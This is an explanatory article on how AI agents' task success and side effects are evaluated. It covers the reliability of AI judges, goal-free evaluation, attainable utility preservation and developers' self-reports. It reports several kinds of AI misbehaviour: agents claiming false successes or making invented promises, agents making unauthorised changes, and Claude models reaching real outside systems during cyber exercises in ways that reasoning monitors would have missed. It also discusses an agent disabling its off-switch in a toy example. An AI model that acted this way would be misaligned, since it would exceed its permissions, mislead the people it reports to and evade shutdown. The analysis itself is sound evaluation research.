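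The study also reports that staff who rechecked the most suspicious 10% of conversations would find 72% of false successes with a word-count program and 13% with the best judge. This comparison is biased against the judge because false successes were much more common in its test conversations, at about 45% compared with about 7% for the program, as the published rates imply. At a rate of 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of conversations would find only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, so 0.83 against 0.64 is a better comparison.

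The results on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, need even more care because the test compared false successes with admitted failures, and both are failures. A perfect judge would answer "not completed" every time and score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.54, but these low scores are little evidence of whether the judges can recognise a failure. A word-count program applied to the agents' sequences of app commands scored 0.95, which shows that it can tell the two kinds of failed run apart. That is less useful to a company than finding the failures among its reported successes.

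### When the judge can see what counts as success

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied an agent that edited a sign-up page in a loop, one change at a time, to attract more users. In one arrangement, the agent itself decided whether to keep each change. In another, a stronger model acted as the judge, reading the page's files, the latest edit and its own earlier verdicts. Simulated users determined the true number of sign-ups, which neither the agent nor the judge could see.

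The researchers then gave the same agent and judge a task with visible requirements, such as an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. They ran each arrangement three times, with six edits per run.

| Who decided | Accepted edits that were no improvement: hidden sign-ups | Visible requirements |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 50% |
| The stronger model | 44% | 0% |

The agent's verdict was useless on both tasks because it accepted everything. The judge did not wrongly accept anything when it could check the page against written requirements. When the sign-ups were hidden, it accepted edits that didn't help and rejected three of the eight that did. It approved one new banner with a list of benefits as a clean change, but sign-ups fell by 23. The judge could work out from the files how long the page was, but nothing in them showed how users would react to its length.

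These are small numbers. The 44% comes from 4 of the 9 edits that the judge accepted, and the simulated users responded only to four page features that Park and Choi had chosen. The simulation is also an imperfect measure of success. When the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, sign-ups rose by 7, but the judge rejected the edit because it would bring in unverified accounts, and many businesses would agree with that decision.

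In the airline example, a judge can determine from the log whether the agent followed the identity policy, but not whether the customer will book again.

### Checking one claim at a time

The best result comes from FaithDetector, a program that Yang and colleagues built to find unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports. It uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each checkable claim, compare it with the log, and return a verdict with the evidence. Its instructions draw on the team's categories of error, such as crediting a real test result to the wrong version of the software. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and logs with only the question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

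| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flags that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |

The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. In one report, the agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this and the plain question did not. But FaithDetector could be too strict. It rejected a claim that an install command had created a file because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, even though that command normally creates it.

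Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their categories. With the plain question, they asked the model for "any" unfaithful claims and counted a claim as passed if the model didn't mention it. Part of the improvement may come from making the model go through every claim.

FaithDetector also answers a narrower question than whether the task succeeded, because an honest report of a failed refund counts as faithful.

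### Why the results differ so much

An AUROC of 0.64 and a macro-F1 of 93% are on different scales and come from different tasks, so they can't be compared directly, but the gap is large enough to need explaining. Mohammadi's experiment tests two possible explanations, the evidence the judge sees and the question it answers.

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk and planted one fault in each of 300 otherwise correct runs. In 200 of them the agent's reply to the customer stayed the same, as when the agent skips an eligibility check and issues the refund anyway. One 14-billion-parameter model judged these runs under four conditions. The score is the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of their fault-free originals that it flagged:

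| The judge saw | Its instruction | Score on faults that left the reply unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | Judge the reply | 0 |
| The reply | Check each step | About 0 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 |

The right instruction raised the score from 0.69 to a perfect 1.00 when the judge could see the steps, but no instruction helped without them. Subtracting false alarms is important because in an earlier run, the judge that saw only replies flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but flagged the fault-free originals just as often.

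Even the step-by-step judge rarely checked the closing message against the record. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the log. The judge caught one of the four every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs. A majority vote of three verdicts from the same model took three times as long and didn't help, because the verdicts usually made the same mistake.

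The judge was also weaker on natural failures than on planted ones. When the same model acted as the agent in 60 runs, a rule-based program found 13 failures, and the step-by-step judge flagged only 6 of them. In the other 7, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that read like a resolution. The judge had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops, in which the reply was only a holding message. The numbers are small, but they fit the finding from tau2-bench that confident wording misleads judges.

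Judges also grade better when they can check more than the log. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let judges use tools to search the web, query a database or inspect a document as the agent had left it. With tools, the F1 of GPT-5 mini rose from 59.0% to 72.4%, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5% to 77.3%. DeepSeek with tools beat all 13 judges without them, including Gemini 3 Pro at 75.1%. Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its F1 to 76.0%, but high effort lowered it to 73.8%.

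In Park and Choi's experiment, the same judge made errors on one task but none on another, where the criterion was visible. This suggests that a judge's accuracy depends on where the evidence of success lies, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so the experiment isolates that effect less well than the other two tests.

Of the possible explanations, these studies test the judge's strength least. The judges that did poorly on tau2-bench all date from 2025 or earlier, while FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra, so a current model might do much better on the same conversations. In Im's comparison, a stronger judge missed fewer forbidden database changes, which also suggests that strength helps. But a newer model isn't always a better judge. In Shi and colleagues' test without tools, GPT-5.1 scored 53.5% and the older GPT-5 scored 61.0%.

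The airline should give the judge access to the payment ledger and require it to name the entry that shows the refund, so that it can't mark the task as passed just because the agent sounded sure.

### Claude's ratings of conversations with Claude

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to assess a million conversations on Claude.ai and a million records from the API, the service through which businesses build Claude into their own software. All were from one week in November 2025. Claude answered a set of questions about them, including whether it had completed the task. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of the Claude.ai conversations and 49% of the API records. On Claude.ai, the rate was 78% for help with personal life and 61% for software development.

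Appel and colleagues checked the Claude.ai ratings against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of conversations. They could read only conversations in which the user had sent feedback, which gave them permission to look. For the API, they used internal and synthetic data. They acknowledge that neither set fully represents real use. Answers to a simple question about task success agreed with the human ratings better than answers to a detailed one, so they used the simple question. They aimed only for "directional accuracy", meaning that higher ratings should go with more success, and they give no rate of agreement in their account of the validation. The 67% is therefore more useful for comparing kinds of work than for estimating how often Claude succeeds.

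The judge also can't see what happened after a conversation. If Claude wrote a program that crashed the next morning, the record wouldn't show the crash. API records show even less, because each contains a single request and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. This may partly explain the lower API success rate, although Appel and colleagues suggest that people on Claude.ai also do better because they can clarify and correct as they go.

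Claude's ratings can differ a lot from benchmark results. According to Anthropic (2026), METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. Using Claude's own ratings and estimates of task length, the success rate falls to half at about 3.5 hours on the API and 19 hours on Claude.ai. Anthropic notes that users break big tasks into steps and bring Claude tasks they expect to work, which could explain the gap. A lenient judge would also make success rates on long tasks look higher, and these data can't rule that out.

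Anthropic has also used these ratings to support larger claims. It had estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. Adjusting for Claude's rated success lowered this to 1.2 points for tasks on Claude.ai and 1.0 for those on the API. If the judge overrates Claude's success, those figures are still too high. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that experienced users were more likely to get successful responses. That comparison can still hold if the judge overrates success, but only if it does so equally for beginners and experienced users.

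There is one more reason for caution. Most of the conversations were with Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet 4.5 also rated them.

### Favouritism towards a judge's own family

Many studies have found that AI judges favour their own answers, a tendency called self-preference. Some judges also favour answers from other models by the same developer. These effects are hard to measure because a strong model's own answer may actually be the better one.

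*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were probably responding to something in the text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge.

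Not every judge has the bias, and its size varies widely. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two weaker Claude models, and the reverse in Llama 3 8B, which scored its own answers lower. In *UDA* (2025), judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did. Even a small bias can determine which of two closely matched models scores higher. In *Play Favorites*, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and GPT-4o's scores was about as large as the bias.

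The evidence on families is more mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that read images and found favouritism in 9 of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models. *Play Favorites* found none within the Llama and Mistral families. The medical study found that judges favoured their family's answers about as much as their own, but it counted each judge's own answers among the family's, so it can't show whether the rest of the family benefited. A 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues, cited in *Who Judges Matters*, found same-family preference even when judges graded with rubrics.

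Most of this research concerns the quality of answers, which is partly a matter of taste. Favouritism may matter less when a judge has to find a refund in a ledger, though these studies don't test that. An airline whose agent and judge come from the same developer can check for favouritism by having another developer's model grade a few hundred of the same logs. When only the first judge passes a log, a person can look up the refund to see whether the pass was correct.

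## Finding unintended effects

An unintended effect is a change, good or bad, that a system caused but that was not part of its objective. The airline's agent would cause a harmful one if it cancelled the customer's return flight along with Friday's, and a useful one if it noticed and removed a duplicate booking. An AI judge that points to the ledger entry for a refund has good evidence that the money went out, but it has none about the return flight unless somebody asked it to check.

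### Why a check built from the objective misses them

A check built from the objective tests only the conditions someone thought to list. If a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel Friday's flight and refund the fare, the check might confirm that the booking is cancelled and the customer has the money. It would pass even if the agent had also cancelled the return flight. The airline can add a condition for the return flight, but nobody can list everything the customer wants left alone. Comparing the whole booking database with the expected one catches every unintended change in the database, but not an email the agent sent to the customer's employer. An unintended effect may also break no written rule, so a reviewer who searches the log for violations can miss it.

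*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often AI agents make unauthorised changes while doing office work. Eleven models each attempted 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Every task came with conditions for success and a separate list of the changes the user had authorised. A program extracted each change the agent made and flagged any that were not on the list. In one kind of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket, which a test that checks only the reply would miss.

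Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. This overestimates hidden side effects because 45 of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous. One, for example, asked the agent to forward an email when two emails fitted the description. These tasks had no success conditions, so every run counted as meeting the goal, and any change the agent made before asking a question counted as unauthorised. On the other 156 tasks, the share was 4.1%.

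The models also differed in how often they made unauthorised changes, which their success rates did not show. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made such changes in 7.5% of its runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%.

### Goal-free evaluation

In 1972 the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed keeping the goal from evaluators so that they wouldn't look only at it. *Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation* (Youker, 2024) traces the idea to the magazine *Consumer Reports*, whose testers don't ask manufacturers what they were trying to achieve. Most evaluators of social programmes at the time measured success against stated goals, and some later recalled that the proposal met with "stunned disbelief".

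Youker sets out four steps:

1. Choose which effects to examine without referring to the goals.
2. Find out what happened, again without the goals as a prompt.
3. Work out whether the programme could have caused it.
4. Judge how far each effect is good, bad or neutral.

The airline could give a reviewer the booking records from before and after the agent's work, along with everything the agent sent, but not the customer's message. She would list two cancelled flights, a refund and an email. A colleague could then compare her list with the message and see that the customer had asked to cancel only one flight.

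The main argument for this approach is that knowing the goal narrows what an evaluator looks for, much as seeing an AI system's answer first can sway a reviewer. The approach also makes her less dependent on the people who run the programme, since they usually wrote its goals. Sometimes nobody can tell her the goals, as in 2005, when anonymous donors funded free college for graduates of the public schools in Kalamazoo, Michigan, but refused to state publicly what they hoped to achieve.

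The objections to goal-free evaluation are mostly practical. Critics have long complained that it has no clear procedure. An evaluator can't examine every effect, so without stated goals she may choose which ones to examine based on her own interests. She can also often guess the goal even if no one tells her. A more basic problem is that she can't tell whether the system met its objective, because a cancelled return flight could be a serious mistake or what the customer wanted.

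There is little evidence on how well goal-free evaluation works. In *Who Needs Goals?*, Youker, Zielinski and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 13 graduate students to a goal-based or a goal-free team to evaluate the same day of training for summer-camp staff. The evaluation's users, 30 occupational therapy students responsible for the training, rated the goal-free report slightly more favourably on a questionnaire, but in a later discussion many found the goal-based one more useful or saw no difference. They did think goal-free evaluation could widen the range of outcomes considered. The study compared opinions of the reports and had no independent record of the training's effects, so it can't show which team missed more of them.

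Goal-free evaluation therefore seems more useful alongside a check of the objective than in place of one. Youker also describes a looser version in which the evaluator may know the goals but treats them like any other possible outcome. For an agent's work, that could mean listing everything that changed before deciding which changes the customer wanted.

### Side effects and baselines

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates what it calls negative side effects with a robot whose goal is to move a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way and the goal doesn't mention vases, the quickest route may involve knocking the vase over. An objective that covers only one aspect of the world implicitly treats the rest as unimportant, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain. An evaluator who bases her check on the same objective won't look for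 the broken vase either.

To call something an effect, she has to compare what happened with something else, called a baseline. The choice makes a difference:

| Baseline | What the airline would compare | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Records just before the agent began | Blames the agent for seats that other people bought in the meantime |
| Inaction | Records as they would be if the agent had never acted | Nobody can observe this directly outside a simulation |
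| Previous practice | What the airline's staff would have done | Can hide a harm that staff also cause |

Suppose staff wrongly cancel the return flight in 2% of such requests and the agent does so in 1%. For every hundred requests, the agent wrongly cancels one more flight than if nothing had been done, but one fewer than staff would. An airline needs the comparison with staff to decide whether to replace its old process, and the comparison with inaction to decide whether to compensate a customer.

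Baselines matter even more when designers use them to train an agent, because the agent may act to bring the world back to the baseline. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the robot had never acted, the vase would have broken. A penalty for departing from that baseline gives the robot a reason to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

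### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some auxiliary goals and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them. At each step, the change is measured against doing nothing. The auxiliary goals can be random, and the designer doesn't need to list things to protect.

Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the total reward the agent could still earn on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes across all the auxiliary goals:

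penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The agent then maximises its ordinary reward *R* minus a scaled version of the penalty:

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) ÷ Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose the airline's agent can cancel the whole trip in one step for a reward of 1, or take longer to cancel only Friday's flight for a reward of 0.9. One auxiliary goal is to move the return flight to another day, and a second is to change a different passenger's seat. If the agent does nothing, it can earn 10 on each auxiliary goal.

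| | Cancel the whole trip | Cancel Friday only |
|---|---|---|
| Still attainable: move the return flight | 0 | 9 |
| Still attainable: change the other seat | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty | 10 | 1 |
| Reward after penalty, λ = 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Reward after penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The agent keeps the return flight when λ is 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, even though the flight isn't part of its main reward. It cancels everything when λ is lowered to 0.1.

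The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. If it covered only losses, an agent could avoid being switched off without being penalized, since staying on makes it more able to achieve almost any goal.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent caused the unwanted side effect in three of them, for example by pushing a crate into a corner where nothing could get it out. The full version of the method got the best outcome in all five, even with random auxiliary goals. Each version with a different baseline failed in at least one world.

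Its best-known weakness is with delayed effects. Suppose the agent will be switched off in two steps unless it disables the off-switch, and one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the experiments' discount on future rewards, that goal is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits a step and then disables it. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent stays on or shuts down. Looking several steps ahead solves this, but the agent then needs an accurate model of its surroundings, and the version without a model failed the off-switch test.

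Other weaknesses follow from the formula. It discourages helpful side effects along with harmful ones. It measures what the agent could still do, so it may miss an email that embarrasses the customer but leaves the agent's options unchanged. It also treats doing nothing as harmless, although inaction can harm a customer who is waiting for a refund. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method scales to more complex environments, but the method is still a way to train agents in simulation. An evaluator can still use the idea by trying a few unrelated requests after the agent has finished. For example, if the airline can no longer change the customer's return flight, the agent may have affected that booking.

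### An algorithm that predicted costs well

A system can have a serious unintended effect while doing exactly what its designers specified. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The software predicts how much each patient's care will cost, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically.

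Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs, so by its stated objective the software worked well for both groups. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The software therefore predicted lower costs for them than for equally sick white patients. Giving equally sick patients the same chance of selection would have raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

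Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with patients' health, separately for each group. The software predicted cost rather than health, and a larger test of its cost predictions would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers trained a version to predict a combination of health and cost, their measure of the bias fell by 84%. The 46.5% figure compares the software with a fairer version of itself, so it doesn't show whether doctors choosing patients without the software would have done better.

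### Real systems in a simulated exercise

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find a secret on a fictional target's machine. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and their instructions did not specify which systems were out of bounds.

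Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise. It blames recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real. This resembles the side effect that Amodei and colleagues described ten years earlier. A grader that checked only whether the model had found the secret would have recorded a pass or a fail and nothing about the outside systems. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal this behavior either, because none combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that could not be solved within bounds.

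The search for the incidents shows that an evaluator can miss unintended effects by leaving out some of the runs. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of runs that it thought might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The fourth was in a set of runs it had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of an internet connection, such as public internet addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

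Searching for outside addresses is useful because it doesn't rely on the model's own account. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, and concluded that they would have missed the worst incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

### Looking for effects in ordinary use

The simplest method is to copy the environment before the agent starts and compare the copy with the environment afterwards. The copy should include records unrelated to the task. A program removes the changes that the task called for, and a person reviews the rest. This method misses changes the agent reversed, such as briefly making a file public, and messages it has already sent. The airline therefore also needs the agent's log.

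Deciding which changes belong on the "expected" list takes judgment. For *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three people reviewed a sample of changes without knowing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and the majority matched the program's verdict on 72 of those. On some other changes, they reached no clear majority.

People outside the task may know about effects that no record shows. The airline could ask the customer's travelling companion whether her booking still works, or ask call-centre staff what they have had to fix. A satisfaction survey sent only to the person who asked for the refund would not include their answers.

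Some effects appear only after release, across thousands of cases. If the airline randomly sends half of its requests to the agent and half to staff, it can compare complaints, disputed payments and repeat calls across the two groups. It should also break these results down by type of customer, since a good average could hide harm to one type, as the cost predictions did.

Incident reports are good evidence that a harm can happen, and a single well-documented report may be enough to justify changing a procedure. They don't reliably show how often the harm happens, because many people never notice or report it. A rise in reports may only mean that the reporting form has become easier to find.

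### Scoring harm separately from completion

Combining task completion and harm into one score lets an agent offset harm to people by finishing more tasks. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) scored the two separately in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, a test of personal assistants. The researchers work for Wajo, which makes Fo, one of the assistants tested. They built a simulated world of businesses and people, gave the assistants errands such as shopping and booking, and then read the final state of every business's records and every mailbox.

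Some tasks contained a trap, such as wording that suggested sending an email the user hadn't approved. An assistant committed a violation if it did something the user hadn't agreed to or made a claim without a source. Each trap had a matched control in which acting was right, so an assistant couldn't get a good score by refusing everything.

| System | Errands completed | Trap runs with a violation | Controls passed |
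|---|---|---|---|
| Fo | 71% | 6% | 91% |
| Fo without its guardrails | 70% | 12% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, basic instructions | 64% | 25% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, basic instructions | 51% | 28% | 94% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, basic instructions | 50% | 41% | 95% |
| OpenClaw, an open-source assistant | 42% | 26% | 92% |

Someone who saw only the completion rates would think GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 Flash were equally good, and that Fo's guardrails made no difference. The guardrails' apparent benefit is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the difference just includes zero.

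Wajo designed the test and also sells the winning product, so an outside replication would be stronger evidence than these figures. The traps also cover only harms that the researchers had listed in advance. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found one effect of the guardrails that they hadn't planned to score. In most of the messages that the privacy guardrail altered, it removed a detail the user had wanted to share, such as travel dates. This changed no grade, but it sometimes left the recipient without necessary information.

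### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Olieslagers and colleagues also read every violation the graders had flagged and removed the disputable ones and the errors. That left Fo with no clear harms in 172 runs, which sounds safer than it is. If a harm occurs with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

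upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Runs without the harm | 95% upper bound on its rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An airline that sees no wrongly cancelled return flights in 300 test runs can't rule out a rate of about 1%. At 1,000 requests a day, that would affect about 10 customers daily. The top row comes from the consumer-agent study, in which Fo never followed instructions planted by a stranger, but had only six runs in which it could have.

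The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Fo's 172 runs came from 60 tasks that it attempted up to three times each. If the runs were all independent, the bound would be 1.7%. If repeats of a task always came out the same way, there would in effect be only 60 runs, and the bound would be nearly 5%. The bound also depends on how well the evaluator can detect the harm. If her check catches only half of the wrongly cancelled flights, the bound after 300 clean runs is about 2%. Covering several harms in one statement also raises the bounds. With five kinds of harm, each bound has to be about 50% larger.

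Evaluators can find rare harms faster by creating situations that provoke them. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to make small, innocent-looking changes to ordinary coding tasks and to write a test for a particular harm. The benchmark includes only tasks that an agent completed and in which it also caused the harm. In one example, the user wants a script that adds one file's contents to another and is safe to run twice. The agent prevents duplicates by emptying the original file, which nobody asked it to do.

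Four stronger models that were not used to build the benchmark completed an average of 95% of its 150 tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm. Human reviewers judged 21 of 25 sampled tasks valid, so a few of the recorded harms may be unfairly counted against the agents. The researchers selected tasks that had already led to harm, so these figures are of almost no use for estimating how often agents damage files in everyday work.

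## When developers report on their own systems

A developer's report on its own system is a self-report in a second sense, since it comes from the company and not from the AI system. Wajo, for example, designed the test in which its own assistant, Fo, came first. Larger developers also report on their own systems. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade.

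### What the company knows and stands to gain

A developer has evidence that nobody else can collect. It has the logs of its internal agents, can ask its staff whether the agents' work was useful, and can test models it hasn't released. Without OpenAI's own reports, outsiders would know very little about how its research agents perform.

The developer also benefits from a good result. Signs of fast progress help it attract investors, customers and staff, and a finding of low risk supports its decision to keep training and releasing models. It can report a good result without falsifying anything, because there are usually several defensible ways to calculate a success rate, and the people choosing among them can see which one looks best. An airline faces the same problem if it buys its refund agent from a supplier that claims in its brochure that the agent resolves 90% of requests. The airline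 has to find out what the supplier counted as "resolved" and which requests the supplier left out.

Companies sometimes disclose things against their own interest. OpenAI, for example, published the audit that led it to retract its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also includes some unflattering findings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary with the same title, mentions an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points to a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Like an agent's admission of failure, such disclosures deserve more trust than good news because a company gains little by inventing a fault, but they don't show that it has disclosed every fault it knows about.

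### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced the goal of building an AI research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defined a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, OpenAI met the goal on time.

The definition sets no success rate, so an agent "can" carry out such tasks whether it completes one in ten or nine in ten. OpenAI's most specific finding about long tasks concerns jobs that would take a person four to eight hours, rather than a few days. A person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful ones over the previous six months. That is compatible with "under human direction", so OpenAI may well have met the goal as it defined it, but an outsider can't tell by how much.

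The most widely repeated figure was that, by mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output. But the figure measures running time, so an agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing usable still adds a full day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the figure more carefully, as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

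OpenAI also reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter was at its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, and that researchers were posting fewer questions in one of its main technical-support channels. It acknowledged that its computing power had grown over the same period, which could also explain the extra experiments. It called its measurement efforts preliminary and warned that overall research probably won't speed up by as much as these figures might imply, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the bottleneck.

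### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI used an AI system, which it calls an agentic classifier, to judge whether agents succeeded at their tasks. The company grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It counted only tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome and excluded those the classifier marked as uncertain. OpenAI's September report doesn't give the classifier's accuracy, and AI judges vary too much in accuracy for a reader to assume a figure.

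Leaving out uncertain cases can make the success rate too high or too low, even though it sounds cautious. If researchers abandon failed work without saying so, many failures will be classed as "uncertain" and the rate will be too high. The rate will be too low if they complain about failures but say nothing when the work is fine, because many successes will then be left out.

It can also create a trend where there is none. In this invented example, agents succeed at exactly 350 of 1,000 tasks in both months:

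| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Successes the classifier confirms | 200 | 300 |
| Failures it confirms | 450 | 350 |
| Uncertain cases, left out | 350 | 350 |
| Reported success rate | 31% | 46% |
| True success rate | 35% | 35% |

The reported rate rises by half because successes have become easier to confirm, perhaps because agents have started to attach test results. The number of uncertain cases stays the same, so publishing that number would not reveal the problem. It would at least let readers work out how wrong the rate could be. If a share *u* of tasks is uncertain and the success rate among the others is *r*, the true rate lies between

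(1 − *u*) × *r* and (1 − *u*) × *r* + *u*

For October in the example, the range is 30% to 65%. To narrow it, someone has to take a random sample of the uncertain tasks and ask the researchers who set them what happened.

### The rise from 23% to 46%

OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report in November, with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

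| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Unaided success is a stricter standard than overall success. If more than half of successful tasks involve an intervention, the unaided rate is less than half the overall rate. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded unaided at 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. The summary in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports this as a 75% failure rate, although agents may have completed some of the other 75% of tasks with human help.

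The larger difficulty is that researchers decide which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and at 25% of those that involved serving code. If those were the only two kinds of task, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 40% of the work would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47%, even if the agents never improved at either.

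In September, OpenAI reported that the use of agents for monitoring had grown notably since January, which gives some reason to suspect a shift of this kind. But it also reported that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. Comparing tasks of similar length removes part of this problem if the estimates of human time are consistent. If the classifier's estimates for the same job grew longer, easier tasks would move into the two-to-four-hour group and raise that group's success rate.

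OpenAI could separate improvement from selection in two ways. It could calculate the success rate for each kind of task in October and then average those rates using March's mix of tasks. It could also save a set of tasks from March as a private benchmark and run every new model on them. The first method may mislead if researchers start picking harder or easier tasks within each kind, and the second may mislead if the saved tasks leak into training data.

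Even so, the agents probably did improve. The rate doubled for one length of task and rose by more than two and a half times for the other, and METR's tests of other tasks show that related abilities grew fast over the same year. But the figures make the size of the improvement look far more certain than it is.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Nobody had to make that sacrifice, so the answers mainly show how highly researchers value the agents. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026), which assessed an earlier Anthropic report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys.

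### METR's review of a low-risk claim

A claim that a system is safe is harder to check than a claim that it works, because the evidence for safety is largely an absence of harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developer didn't intend. The previous rating was "very low".

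The argument links several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment which Anthropic hasn't noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from any such misalignment. Anthropic lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this review isn't independent.

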